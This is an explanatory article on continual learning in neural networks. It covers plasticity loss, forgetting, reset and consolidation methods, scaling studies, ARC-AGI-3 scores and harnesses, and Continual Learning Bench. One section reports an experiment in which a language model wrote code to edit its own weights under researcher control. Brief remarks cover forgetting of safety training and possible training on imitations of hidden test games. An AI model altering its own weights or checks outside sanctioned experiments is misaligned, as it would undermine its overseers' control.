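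Another test produced a milder decline. An 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, with five new kinds added at a time and all the old images kept in the training data. It did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images up to 40 kinds, but its accuracy was 5% lower by 100 kinds.

### An ant that forgets how to walk

The reinforcement learning test used a simulated ant-like robot, rewarded mainly for moving forward. Every 2 million steps, the experimenters changed the friction between its feet and the floor to a value between 0.02 and 2. The ant learned with PPO, a policy gradient method common in robotics and language model training. On average over 100 runs, it did well until the friction first changed, and then did worse and worse.

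Dohare and colleagues then kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. The average reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. Researchers typically stop such experiments at 3 million steps, which would hide the problem. A reinforcement learner's data change even when its environment doesn't, because each new policy leads it into different situations. The collapse involved both failures, since the ant lost a good gait and then couldn't relearn it.

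Part of the trouble came from Adam, the usual method for setting the size of each weight update. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the standard settings, the newest gradient counts for 0.1 in the first average and 0.001 in the second, so a gradient far larger than all the earlier ones produces an update about 3.2 times the step size (0.1/√0.001). Dohare and colleagues changed both figures to 0.01, which reduces that update to 0.1 times the step size. The ant then did much better, but its performance still declined after the first two changes in friction.

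### Dead units, large weights and copies

A common type of hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If training makes the sum negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Its gradient is then zero too, so training can't change its incoming weights, and the unit is dead. In a series of 800 handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different way, up to 25% of the units died, compared with about 60% when the Adam optimizer was used.

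The surviving weights also tended to grow, which often slows learning. And the units became more alike. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the *effective rank* of a layer:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the kth singular value of the layer's outputs divided by the sum of all the singular values. Each singular value measures the outputs' strength in one independent direction. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the effective rank is about 1.2, so the layer has little variety for new learning to build on.

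Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, explain mathematically why further training doesn't repair the damage. They identify two traps for gradient descent, frozen units and cloned units. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they remain copies. Joudaki and colleagues also find that compressing what a network has learned, which helps it generalise when the data are fixed, pushes it towards these traps. Methods that engineers chose for networks trained only once may therefore be poor for continual learning. In Dohare and colleagues' digit tests, three popular techniques, Adam, dropout and normalisation, made the loss of plasticity worse.

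### Replacing the least useful units

A new network has small, varied, random weights and few dead units. *Continual backpropagation* restores a little of this variety throughout training. After each ordinary update, the algorithm goes through every layer as follows:

1. It updates each unit's usefulness score, u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the w are its outgoing weights.
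2. It excludes units that are too new to judge.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of the number of remaining units to a counter. When the counter passes 1, it selects the unit with the lowest score.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights, score and age to zero, and subtracts 1 from the counter.

For a unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.3, the update adds 0.01 × 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.016 to the score, while for a dead unit it adds nothing. In the test with 100 kinds of object, the fraction of units replaced at each update was 1 in 100,000, so a layer of 512 units replaced one about every 200 updates.

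The new unit doesn't affect the network's answers at first because its outgoing weights are zero. But it responds to some inputs, so training can increase those weights if the unit is useful. Its score also starts at zero, so the algorithm would soon replace it again without the waiting period in step 2.

Continual backpropagation maintained accuracy over 5,000 pairs of pictures and eliminated the decline in the 100-object test. For the ant, it also needed a small penalty on large weights, and the results depended on choosing a good replacement rate. The penalty alone prevented the decline only when it was strong, and a strong penalty kept the ant from finding a better gait.

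An operator could instead start a new network for every task. On the pictures, continual backpropagation ended up only slightly more accurate than a new network, but it learned much faster. On the 5,000th pair, it reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the data, while the new network needed about 125. A company with plenty of stored data and computing power might accept that delay, but a robot that keeps little old data would have to learn to walk again after every reset.

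Later methods use different rules for choosing what to reset. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* describes a method that resets a unit when its activity rate collapses, and reports better results than competing methods on a range of problems. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, reset individual weights instead. In small networks and in networks with layer normalisation, this worked better than resetting units. Layer normalisation is a standard part of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. But in a transformer that classified images, no reset method helped much until the researchers modified the normalisation, and even then some plasticity loss remained. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers That Never Stop Learning*, found that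 in such networks the attention modules, which combine information from different parts of the image, became unstable, and the feed-forward modules lost even more plasticity.

### Protecting old skills

Continual backpropagation doesn't prevent forgetting, as Dohare and colleagues acknowledge, and may make it worse. Its usefulness scores depend only on current data, so if the ant spends a long time on a rough floor, the units it needs on ice may get low scores, and the algorithm may replace them.

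One defence is *replay*, which mixes old data with new data during training. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposed that the brain does something similar. On this account, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and then reinstates them in the neocortex, which learns slowly from a mixture of old and new.

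Replay needs more storage as a system learns more tasks. If storage is limited to a million examples, the system can keep 100,000 from each of ten tasks, but only 1,000 from each of 1,000 tasks. Old data can also become wrong, which is why Domberg and Schildbach discarded the data their robots had collected before a fault.

Another defence is to penalise changes to important weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the best-known version, *elastic weight consolidation*. After learning task A, the network learns task B by minimising

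L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is a weight, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ, which comes from the Fisher information, estimates how quickly performance on task A would worsen if that weight moved. λ sets the overall importance of the old task. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, which is stiffer for weights that task A depends on more. If λ is 1, moving a weight by 0.1 from its old value adds 0.05 to the penalty when Fᵢ is 10, but only 0.00005 when Fᵢ is 0.01.

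Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on images of digits with shuffled pixels. With ordinary training, the network forgot old tasks, and penalizing changes to every weight equally left it too little freedom to learn new ones. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned the new tasks and retained the old ones. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, with scores scaled so that human-level play in every game would total 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time, whereas with elastic weight consolidation it learned to play several.

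The penalties can be combined into one, so they need not take up more memory as tasks accumulate, but the combined penalty holds the weights more tightly with each task. Suppose every task pulls equally hard on one weight, all the old tasks need it to be 0, and a new task needs it to be 1. The best compromise is 1/2 after one old task and 1/100 after 99. The same plain averaging kept the route program on the closed bridge for 429 mornings. A large network has many weights that the old tasks don't need, so the problem takes longer to appear, but a network that protects everything it has learned will eventually have little room to learn anything else.

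A system can also give each task a separate module and freeze the old ones. This completely prevents forgetting, but as Dohare and colleagues point out, the memory needed grows without limit. The system also needs a way to choose which module to use. PackNet avoids the growth in memory by reserving part of a single network for each task, but it requires knowing in advance how many tasks there will be.

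### A fast learner and a slow one

*Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines some of these ideas in a method called FAME, developed largely at the University of Alberta. A fast network learns each new task, and a slow network, the *meta learner*, stores the skills from all of them.

When a task begins, FAME briefly tries three starting points: the fast network from the previous task, the slow network and a random one. It trains the fast network from whichever works best. Near the end of the task, it saves a small sample of situations and actions, and the slow network learns from the samples of every task so far. FAME still uses replay, but in the game experiments it keeps only about 1% or 2% of each task's data.

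Sun and colleagues tested FAME on sequences of ten robot-arm tasks. In the table below, forgetting is the average drop in success rate between the end of a task and the end of the sequence. The learning score compares progress on new tasks with that of a fresh network, which scores 0.

| Method | Final success rate on all tasks | Learning of new tasks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start for each task | 9% | 0.00 | 71 points |
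| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4% | −0.27 | 43 points |
| Averaging training targets over past tasks | 1% | −0.53 | 7 points |
| PackNet | 49% | −0.19 | 0 points |
| FAME (better version) | 77% | 0.00 | 2 points |

The average success rate just after training, calculated by adding the forgetting to the final success rate, was 80% for the fresh starts, 49% for PackNet and only 8% for averaging, which forgot little mainly because it hadn't learned much.

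FAME retained almost everything without slowing new learning, but on these tasks its experience didn't help it learn faster than a fresh network. It did learn faster on several sets of video games. The main limitation is that the experimenters signaled when each task began. A robot at work would have to detect the change itself, and it would sometimes miss one or raise a false alarm. Ten tasks are also too few to show whether FAME would keep working well for years.

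### Sutton's cure

In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. He proposed giving every weight its own step size, which the system would learn from experience. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. Like elastic weight consolidation, this would protect some weights more than others, but the system would learn which ones to protect. He would combine the learned step sizes with the random new units of continual backpropagation.

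The published evidence does not yet support such a strong claim. Dohare and colleagues tested the new units, which address plasticity but not forgetting. Sutton said he and Javed hope to achieve the full combination at Oak Lab in the next couple of years. FAME shows that a system can avoid nearly all forgetting over ten clearly separated tasks, but an unbroken stream of experience is harder.

Javed doubted that developers could add learned step sizes to an existing model. A model has to learn them along with everything else, so developers would need to train a new one from scratch. He said Cursor can do without them because it learns from large batches of data. A robot or personal assistant has only a single stream of experience, and updating a whole model on one example at a time damages what it has already learned.

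### Whether size solves the problem

Large networks lose plasticity more slowly than small ones. In Dohare and colleagues' digit tests, the loss was worst in the smallest networks, but even networks with 10,000 units per layer lost some plasticity.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested eight language models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. At intervals, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and then discarded it.

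Every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese less well. For the smallest, the decline started after the first cycle, and for one with 83 million parameters after the seventh. The researchers fitted this formula to the starting points:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training before the decline starts, and P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts that the decline starts at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and at 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. This fits an earlier study by Springer and colleagues, who found that billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, but saw no consistent effect in 7-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion.

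The formula predicts when a model's ability to learn starts to decline, not when the model becomes unable to learn. The model learns Vietnamese best at the point where the decline starts, and the decline can be slow. The 27-million-parameter model took 320 billion tokens to fall back to the level it had reached after the first cycle. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so training for a long time on unchanging data can cause the problem too.

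If a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5 billion tokens every five hours, roughly the pace of Cursor's loop, it would reach the predicted start of the decline in about a year. A trillion-parameter model would take about 62 years, but that estimate extrapolates the formula to a model about 3,000 times larger than any used to fit it. Reinforcement learning could also cause the decline sooner, as it did for the ant.

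Loss of plasticity is therefore unlikely to trouble the developers of a very large model who update it a few times and then replace it. Dohare and colleagues expect little benefit from their method in ordinary fine-tuning. Loss of plasticity is a greater risk for the small networks that control robots, such as the ant's policy, which had only two hidden layers of 256 units each. Forgetting remains a concern at any size, and a large model can forget its safety training.

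### Models that edit their own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tried changing a model's weights without gradient descent. They gave the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 its graded answers to mathematics problems and let it write code to inspect and change its own weights. It could test its edits on practice problems, but the software blocked ordinary training.

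One of its tools replaced a weight matrix W with W − αuuᵀW, where u is a direction in the model's internal state and α is a fraction. This edit weakens the matrix's output along u and leaves the rest of its output unchanged. For example, the model can use it to weaken a direction associated with endless repetition. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens, while the edited model solved the problem.

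The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems. Among the smaller models, which did worse, the 2-billion-parameter version made no edit and the 9-billion-parameter version reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The largest model also repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise. The damaged copy could solve almost nothing. The repair restored 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks, although the model had used only text problems to find the fault.

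Fewer of the edited model's answers hit the token limit, so the improvement may have come largely from fixing this fault rather than from learning new mathematics. Every session also started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another. The experiment therefore did not test whether a model could edit itself hundreds of times without losing old skills or the ability to improve.

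## ARC-AGI-3: a frozen model that works out unfamiliar games

A network whose weights never change can't forget old skills or lose plasticity, but it has to handle anything new with what it can hold in working memory. Testing whether that is enough is hard because whoever writes the test has to choose the new situations in advance, as Domberg and Schildbach chose the socks for their model car and Behdin and colleagues chose how fast their pendulum would rust. A test can at most hide those situations from the system and the people who built it.

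DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tested whether AI agents could adapt to unexpected changes in a programme called SAIL-ON, announced in 2019. Some teams invented changes to familiar settings, such as new rules for Monopoly. Other teams built agents that had to notice and adapt to these changes without knowing them in advance. Those agents started from a game they knew. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player isn't told the aim.

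### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, describes the games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, its actions can include up to five keys, undoing a move and clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. It has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

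The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go", so that players could rely only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes, gravity and other agents with goals. They also required the games to differ from existing video games and from each other. After the easy opening levels, a player who acts at random should win less than once in 10,000 attempts.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation keeps 55 to test commercial models and another 55 for its own competition. These hidden games are harder than the public ones and have mostly different mechanics. The test games need to be hidden from developers as well as models, because developers can build software suited to the games they know. In an early trial, researchers who knew three of the public games built software to help Claude Opus 4.6 play. The software raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version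 of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that hand-built strategies don't carry over to games their authors haven't seen.

To set a human standard, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and a game could qualify only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

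### Counting moves

The score depends on how many actions the AI needs. For each level, the human baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the AI completes the level in a actions, its score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. An AI that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)², or 0.64, and one that takes 40 actions scores 0.25. Without the square, the slower AI would score 0.5, which the foundation considered too generous to trial and error. To save money, testers stop the AI at five times the baseline, here 100 actions, where the score would be 0.04. An unfinished level scores zero.

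Later levels count for more, with the fifth given five times the weight of the first. An AI that beats the baseline on a level earns slightly more than full marks for it. This can make up for a slow level in the same game, although no game can score above 100%. A total close to 100% can therefore include a few levels on which the AI was slower than people.

The score counts only moves in the game, so it measures how much experience the AI needed, not how much computing it used. The AI can think for any length of time between moves. The standard is higher than ordinary human play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

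### From below 1% to 100%

When the games came out, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports the foundation's analysis of 160 runs by two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and the foundation tested it with two *harnesses*, the software that shows the model each frame and passes its chosen action to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% on the hidden games with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. In a run with OpenAI's tools, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The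 foundation found that once a frontier model had worked out a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people. The foundation had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

Other developers caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% in November, and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The difference between the harnesses remained large, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports:

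| Model | Standard harness | Developer's own memory tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

Smaller models are still far behind on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.6%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%. They scored 81.7% and 61.3% respectively on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the model sees worked examples and has to infer the rule. On ARC-AGI-3, the model has to act to get its evidence, and working out what evidence it needs is evidently much harder for these models than inferring a rule from well-chosen examples.

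The best results were also expensive. Astra's 99.9% score cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### What the model can remember between moves

On each turn, a model playing these games reasons privately, then writes a shorter visible reply containing its action and any notes. The standard harness tells the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn. OpenAI said in July that the harness discarded the private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out much of the game again each time.

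The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most about 42 frames. The sixth level of one public game takes people about 50 actions. A model could therefore lose the record of its first moves on a level before finishing it, unless it had written down what they showed.

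OpenAI's settings keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. They also turn on *compaction*, which means the model summarises the conversation when it gets too long and continues from the summary. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models to work this way, so the standard harness makes them rely on a kind of memory they weren't trained to use.

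The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's reply that a common setup without special settings keeps comparisons between developers fair. The foundation now publishes both kinds of result, but it still believes that a truly general AI should be able to win with the standard harness, where the model itself has to decide what to write down.

Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort also suggest that memory was the bottleneck. With OpenAI's tools, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. With the standard harness, its score fell from 62.7% at maximum effort to 17.5% at low effort, but rose to 35.2% with reasoning switched off. The rise may have occurred because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the standard harness preserves.

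OpenAI's memory tools contain no knowledge of the games and only preserve what the model has worked out, so The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in crediting the harness for Astra's 99.9%. But comparing that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is misleading, because Sol used the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%.

Outside groups had already shown that a harness could raise scores substantially without any change to the weights. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness with long-term memory and a place to run code, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games using it. The same model scored 95.35% in Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and Zeng, Wang and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 and kept the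 better result. Even so, reruns alone are unlikely to explain a rise as large as 13% to 95% with the same weights.

### How fixed weights can produce new behaviour

Training can prepare a frozen policy for games it has never seen. Suppose a developer trains a policy on thousands of short games, each with two buttons and ten turns. In each game, one button, chosen at random, earns a point every time the policy presses it, and the other earns nothing.

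Neither button is better on average, so the policy gains nothing by learning to prefer one of them. Without memory, it will average 5 points. If it can see its earlier presses and their results, it can start with either button, then keep pressing it if it won or switch if it didn't. This earns 9.5 points on average, because only the first press is a guess. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthens that behaviour. The developer can then freeze the weights, and the policy will still find the winning button in each new game.

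The weights now hold a method for finding things out, and working memory holds the facts about the current game. Learning this method requires varied training, because if pressing the left button had always won, the policy would have learned only to press left.

Training can also produce a narrower method than its results suggest. A policy that chooses a button after the first press and keeps it for the rest of the game would also average 9.5 points, so the training scores can't distinguish it from a policy that switches after every loss. If the winning button changes halfway through a new game, the switching policy loses one point before it switches, while the other policy loses all five remaining points. A developer who hadn't thought to test for such a change wouldn't know which policy training had produced.

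The robot controller LocoFormer learned to adapt in a similar way, by practising on randomly generated bodies. Large language models get much more varied training. They first learn to predict all kinds of text, and then reinforcement learning rewards them for solving problems where their first idea often fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the new model to a combination of research in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

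Zeng and colleagues' harness sets out the resulting method in explicit steps. The model first decides which coloured cells form objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action will change them, and checks the program against everything that has happened in the game so far. If the predictions are right, it plans its next moves by simulating them in the program. When an observation contradicts the program, the model revises it. *Tycho* (2026) describes a similar system and notes that moves made to test an idea count towards the same limit as the moves needed to win.

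The program does the same job as the world model in Domberg and Schildbach's robots. Their car needed thousands of steps to adapt to the socks, because it had to adjust the weights of a neural network from noisy sensor readings. A game player that can write "this button moves the red block one cell left" may need to press the button only once or twice.

### Astra's notes

Astra wrote its notes in a compact shorthand it made up as it played. In one game, the player clicks on controls to lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. Astra recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Another note listed the coordinates of each control next to a symbol for what it did. In another game, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the time, the player's position, what the player was carrying and the direction it faced.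 That note takes 37 characters, while the full frame has 4,096 cells.

When Astra could also run code, it built tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, and later added programs for combat and moving patrols and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so the foundation treats those runs as a combined result of the model and its software.

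*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that relies on notes to a similar extent but uses a much weaker model. It runs a compressed open-weight model on one graphics card for nine hours, without internet access. The agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. When its working memory fills up, it continues from the files. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, and its weights did not change in response to the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices together, including some reinforcement learning before the test, so the score can't be credited to the files alone.

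Astra scored 62.7% with notes like these, which are easy to inspect. Its best scores, including 99.9%, came from the harness that preserves its private reasoning. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning even to the foundation, so outsiders can't inspect all of the memory behind those scores.

### Whether the weights have to change

Sutton and Javed argue that an agent has to keep changing its weights, because the experience it most needs exists only in deployment. No training set contains the habits of a particular household or the wear in a particular machine. In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument about office work. He compared today's models to a series of saxophone students. Each has to leave after the first mistake, and the next one can't learn to play from written notes on what went wrong, however good the notes are.

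People on the other side accept that much of the useful experience comes after release, but they think working memory and notes can hold it if the model uses them well enough. The results on the hidden games support this. Each game's rules could be learned only by playing it, and Astra worked them out with fixed weights, usually in fewer moves than the median person. A frozen model can therefore act on knowledge that wasn't in its training data.

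Sutton's side could reply that Astra learned to explore and reason during training and only had to fill in new facts during the games, as the two-button policy does. How new the games were to Astra also matters. Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer can still train it on thousands of imitations. The foundation believes something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its two earlier tests. Gemini 3 used those tests' colour code in its reasoning, though it wasn't in the prompt. The hidden games' different mechanics make this shortcut harder for ARC-AGI-3, but the foundation can't rule it out without seeing the training data.

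The games also suit written rules unusually well. The foundation acknowledges that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals are closed-ended. One press can show what a button does, and the next press will do the same. If a button worked only some of the time, a player would need roughly 200 presses to tell with reasonable confidence whether it worked 60% of the time or 50%. A model could keep a tally in its notes, but only if it already suspected the button was worth tracking. Training can adjust the weights to many weak patterns at once, including ones that nobody thought to record. Lyft's system does this on a small scale when it combines thousands of trips into its estimates for each part of a city.

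The test also doesn't measure physical skill. The game waits while the model thinks, but a robot that is losing its balance has to react immediately. Physical skills are also hard to put into notes, as Patel's example of saxophone students shows. The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, won't measure physical skill either. Faisal reports that it is planned for early 2027 and will be about inventing new ideas.

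Model size also matters. The small model in Fallah and colleagues' tests benefited from updates to its weights but not from examples in its working memory. Small models' low scores on ARC-AGI-3 fit that result. Notes may be enough for a company that can afford a frontier model, but a robot that must run a small network on battery power may still need to change its weights.

Finally, a game lasts only minutes for a human player, and Astra didn't have to use what it learned in earlier games to do better at later ones. *Continual-ARC* (2026) describes an early test of this kind of improvement, in which the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro played a series of ARC-AGI-3 games with several simple kinds of memory. Only a basic store of past demonstrations helped by more than chance. It cut the model's spending by 13% on repeated games but saved nothing on new ones. The experiment covered one model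 and a few lightweight methods, so better methods may do more.

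## Continual Learning Bench: measuring whether experience makes an agent better

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model adapts within one unfamiliar game, but an agent that works for the same firm all year should also improve from one job to the next. A high score doesn't show that an agent improves this way. In *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), language models played 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits that a player could exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 340 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets), while Gemini 3.1 Pro won 76. When the researchers wiped the models' memory after every hand, Sonnet still won 317 and Gemini about 44. Sonnet was a much better player, but experience added only about 23 big blinds to its winnings, compared with 33 to Gemini's.

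### Six jobs with something to discover

The poker hands are part of Continual Learning Bench, which researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the company Snorkel AI released in June 2026. The benchmark has 301 problems in six sequences. Besides playing poker, the agent fixes 19 bugs in two software projects, maps the transmitters in a radio band from 90 scans, and estimates survival rates for a fictional disease from 20 sets of patient data. It also answers 40 questions about a database and makes 12 annual sales forecasts for a furniture retailer.

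Asawa and colleagues set three conditions for a valid task. It must leave *headroom*, meaning that a system starts well below the maximum score and can't close the gap with knowledge from its general training. Its problems must share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's habits. Earlier problems must provide evidence about that structure, for example through error messages or failed tests. Two or three experts in each field also checked that the tasks were realistic.

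These conditions rule out stringing existing exam questions together. Asawa (2026), in a talk also titled *Continual Learning Bench*, gave the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition. Its problems have little in common, so solving one doesn't help much with the next, and a model's failure to improve would not show that it couldn't learn.

### Forty questions about an unfamiliar database

In the database task, the agent gets a database of Amazon products and reviews in ten tables, with no description of them. The designers disguised the column names, changing "price" to "prc" and the marker for a verified purchase to "vrf". They also stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments.

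The agent explores by running up to 15 queries in SQL, the standard database language, before each answer. A correct answer scores 1 − q/15, where q is the number of queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. Suppose the question is how many electronics reviews came from verified purchases. An agent that already knows the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93, while one that has to find them again might need three and score 0.80.

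After question 20, the designers migrate the database to a new layout. Some old queries stop working. Others still run but give wrong answers, which is worse. For example, electronics products get a new column of updated prices, but the old column remains, so an agent that uses the old one gets an outdated price and no error message. Other facts, such as the meaning of "vrf" in the electronics reviews, remain true, so the agent has to work out which of its beliefs to drop.

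Asawa said that the researchers tell the agent about the migration and tell it when its answers are wrong. Many real changes come with no announcement and no feedback on errors. The designers also chose this change in advance, as with the model car's socks.

### Measuring the gain

Asawa and colleagues run each system through a sequence of problems with its memory intact, and again with its memory reset before every problem. The *gain* on a problem is the reward with memory minus the reward without it. If a problem is unusually hard for a system, both rewards should be low, so the difficulty largely cancels out.

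Rewards in poker and database work have different scales, so the researchers divide the average gain by the headroom:

normalised gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum − average without)

If a system averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.00, its normalised gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. In the database task, the coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, averaged about 0.21 without memory and 0.55 with it, a normalised gain of 44%.

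A system can show a large gain and still perform poorly. A system whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.325 also captures 25% of its headroom, but it still scores lower than the first system did without memory. The researchers therefore also report cost and a normalised reward, which uses the same formula as gain but gives every system the same baseline, the score of GPT-5.4 without memory.

### Keeping everything

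The first evaluation covered 12 combinations of model and memory method. The simplest method keeps the whole history in the model's working memory. In the notepad method, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, and ACE updates a playbook of lessons after every problem. Claude Code keeps one long conversation, with compaction. The table gives the main results and the cost of one pass through all six tasks.

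| Memory | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Whole history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
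| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history beats dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as keeping the whole history with the same model and gained less than half as much. The conclusion is too strong for Mem0, which matched the whole history on gain and cost and trailed only on reward. Claude Code's gain is also within the margin of error of the winner's. Those margins are probably too narrow, because the researchers ran most systems five times with memory but only once without it, and did not account for the uncertainty in the single run.

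The results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The published totals imply that Sonnet with its whole history captured 71% of the headroom in forecasting furniture sales, about 25% in the database task and only 3% in poker. Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of its overall gain. With the notepad, Sonnet captured 75% of the headroom in sales forecasting but won only 115 big blinds at poker, compared with 317 without memory.

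The sequences are short compared with a working life. In another talk, *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), Asawa cautioned that tasks of this length may not have exposed the limits of keeping everything. An agent that handles thousands of problems will eventually have to discard or summarise some of what it has kept.

### Wrong beliefs and stale notes

In the database task, Asawa and colleagues often saw systems hold on to early mistakes even after learning that their answers were wrong. Asawa suggested that written notes can make this worse, because a model may be confident in what it has already recorded and find it harder to revise. The researchers had not tested this explanation.

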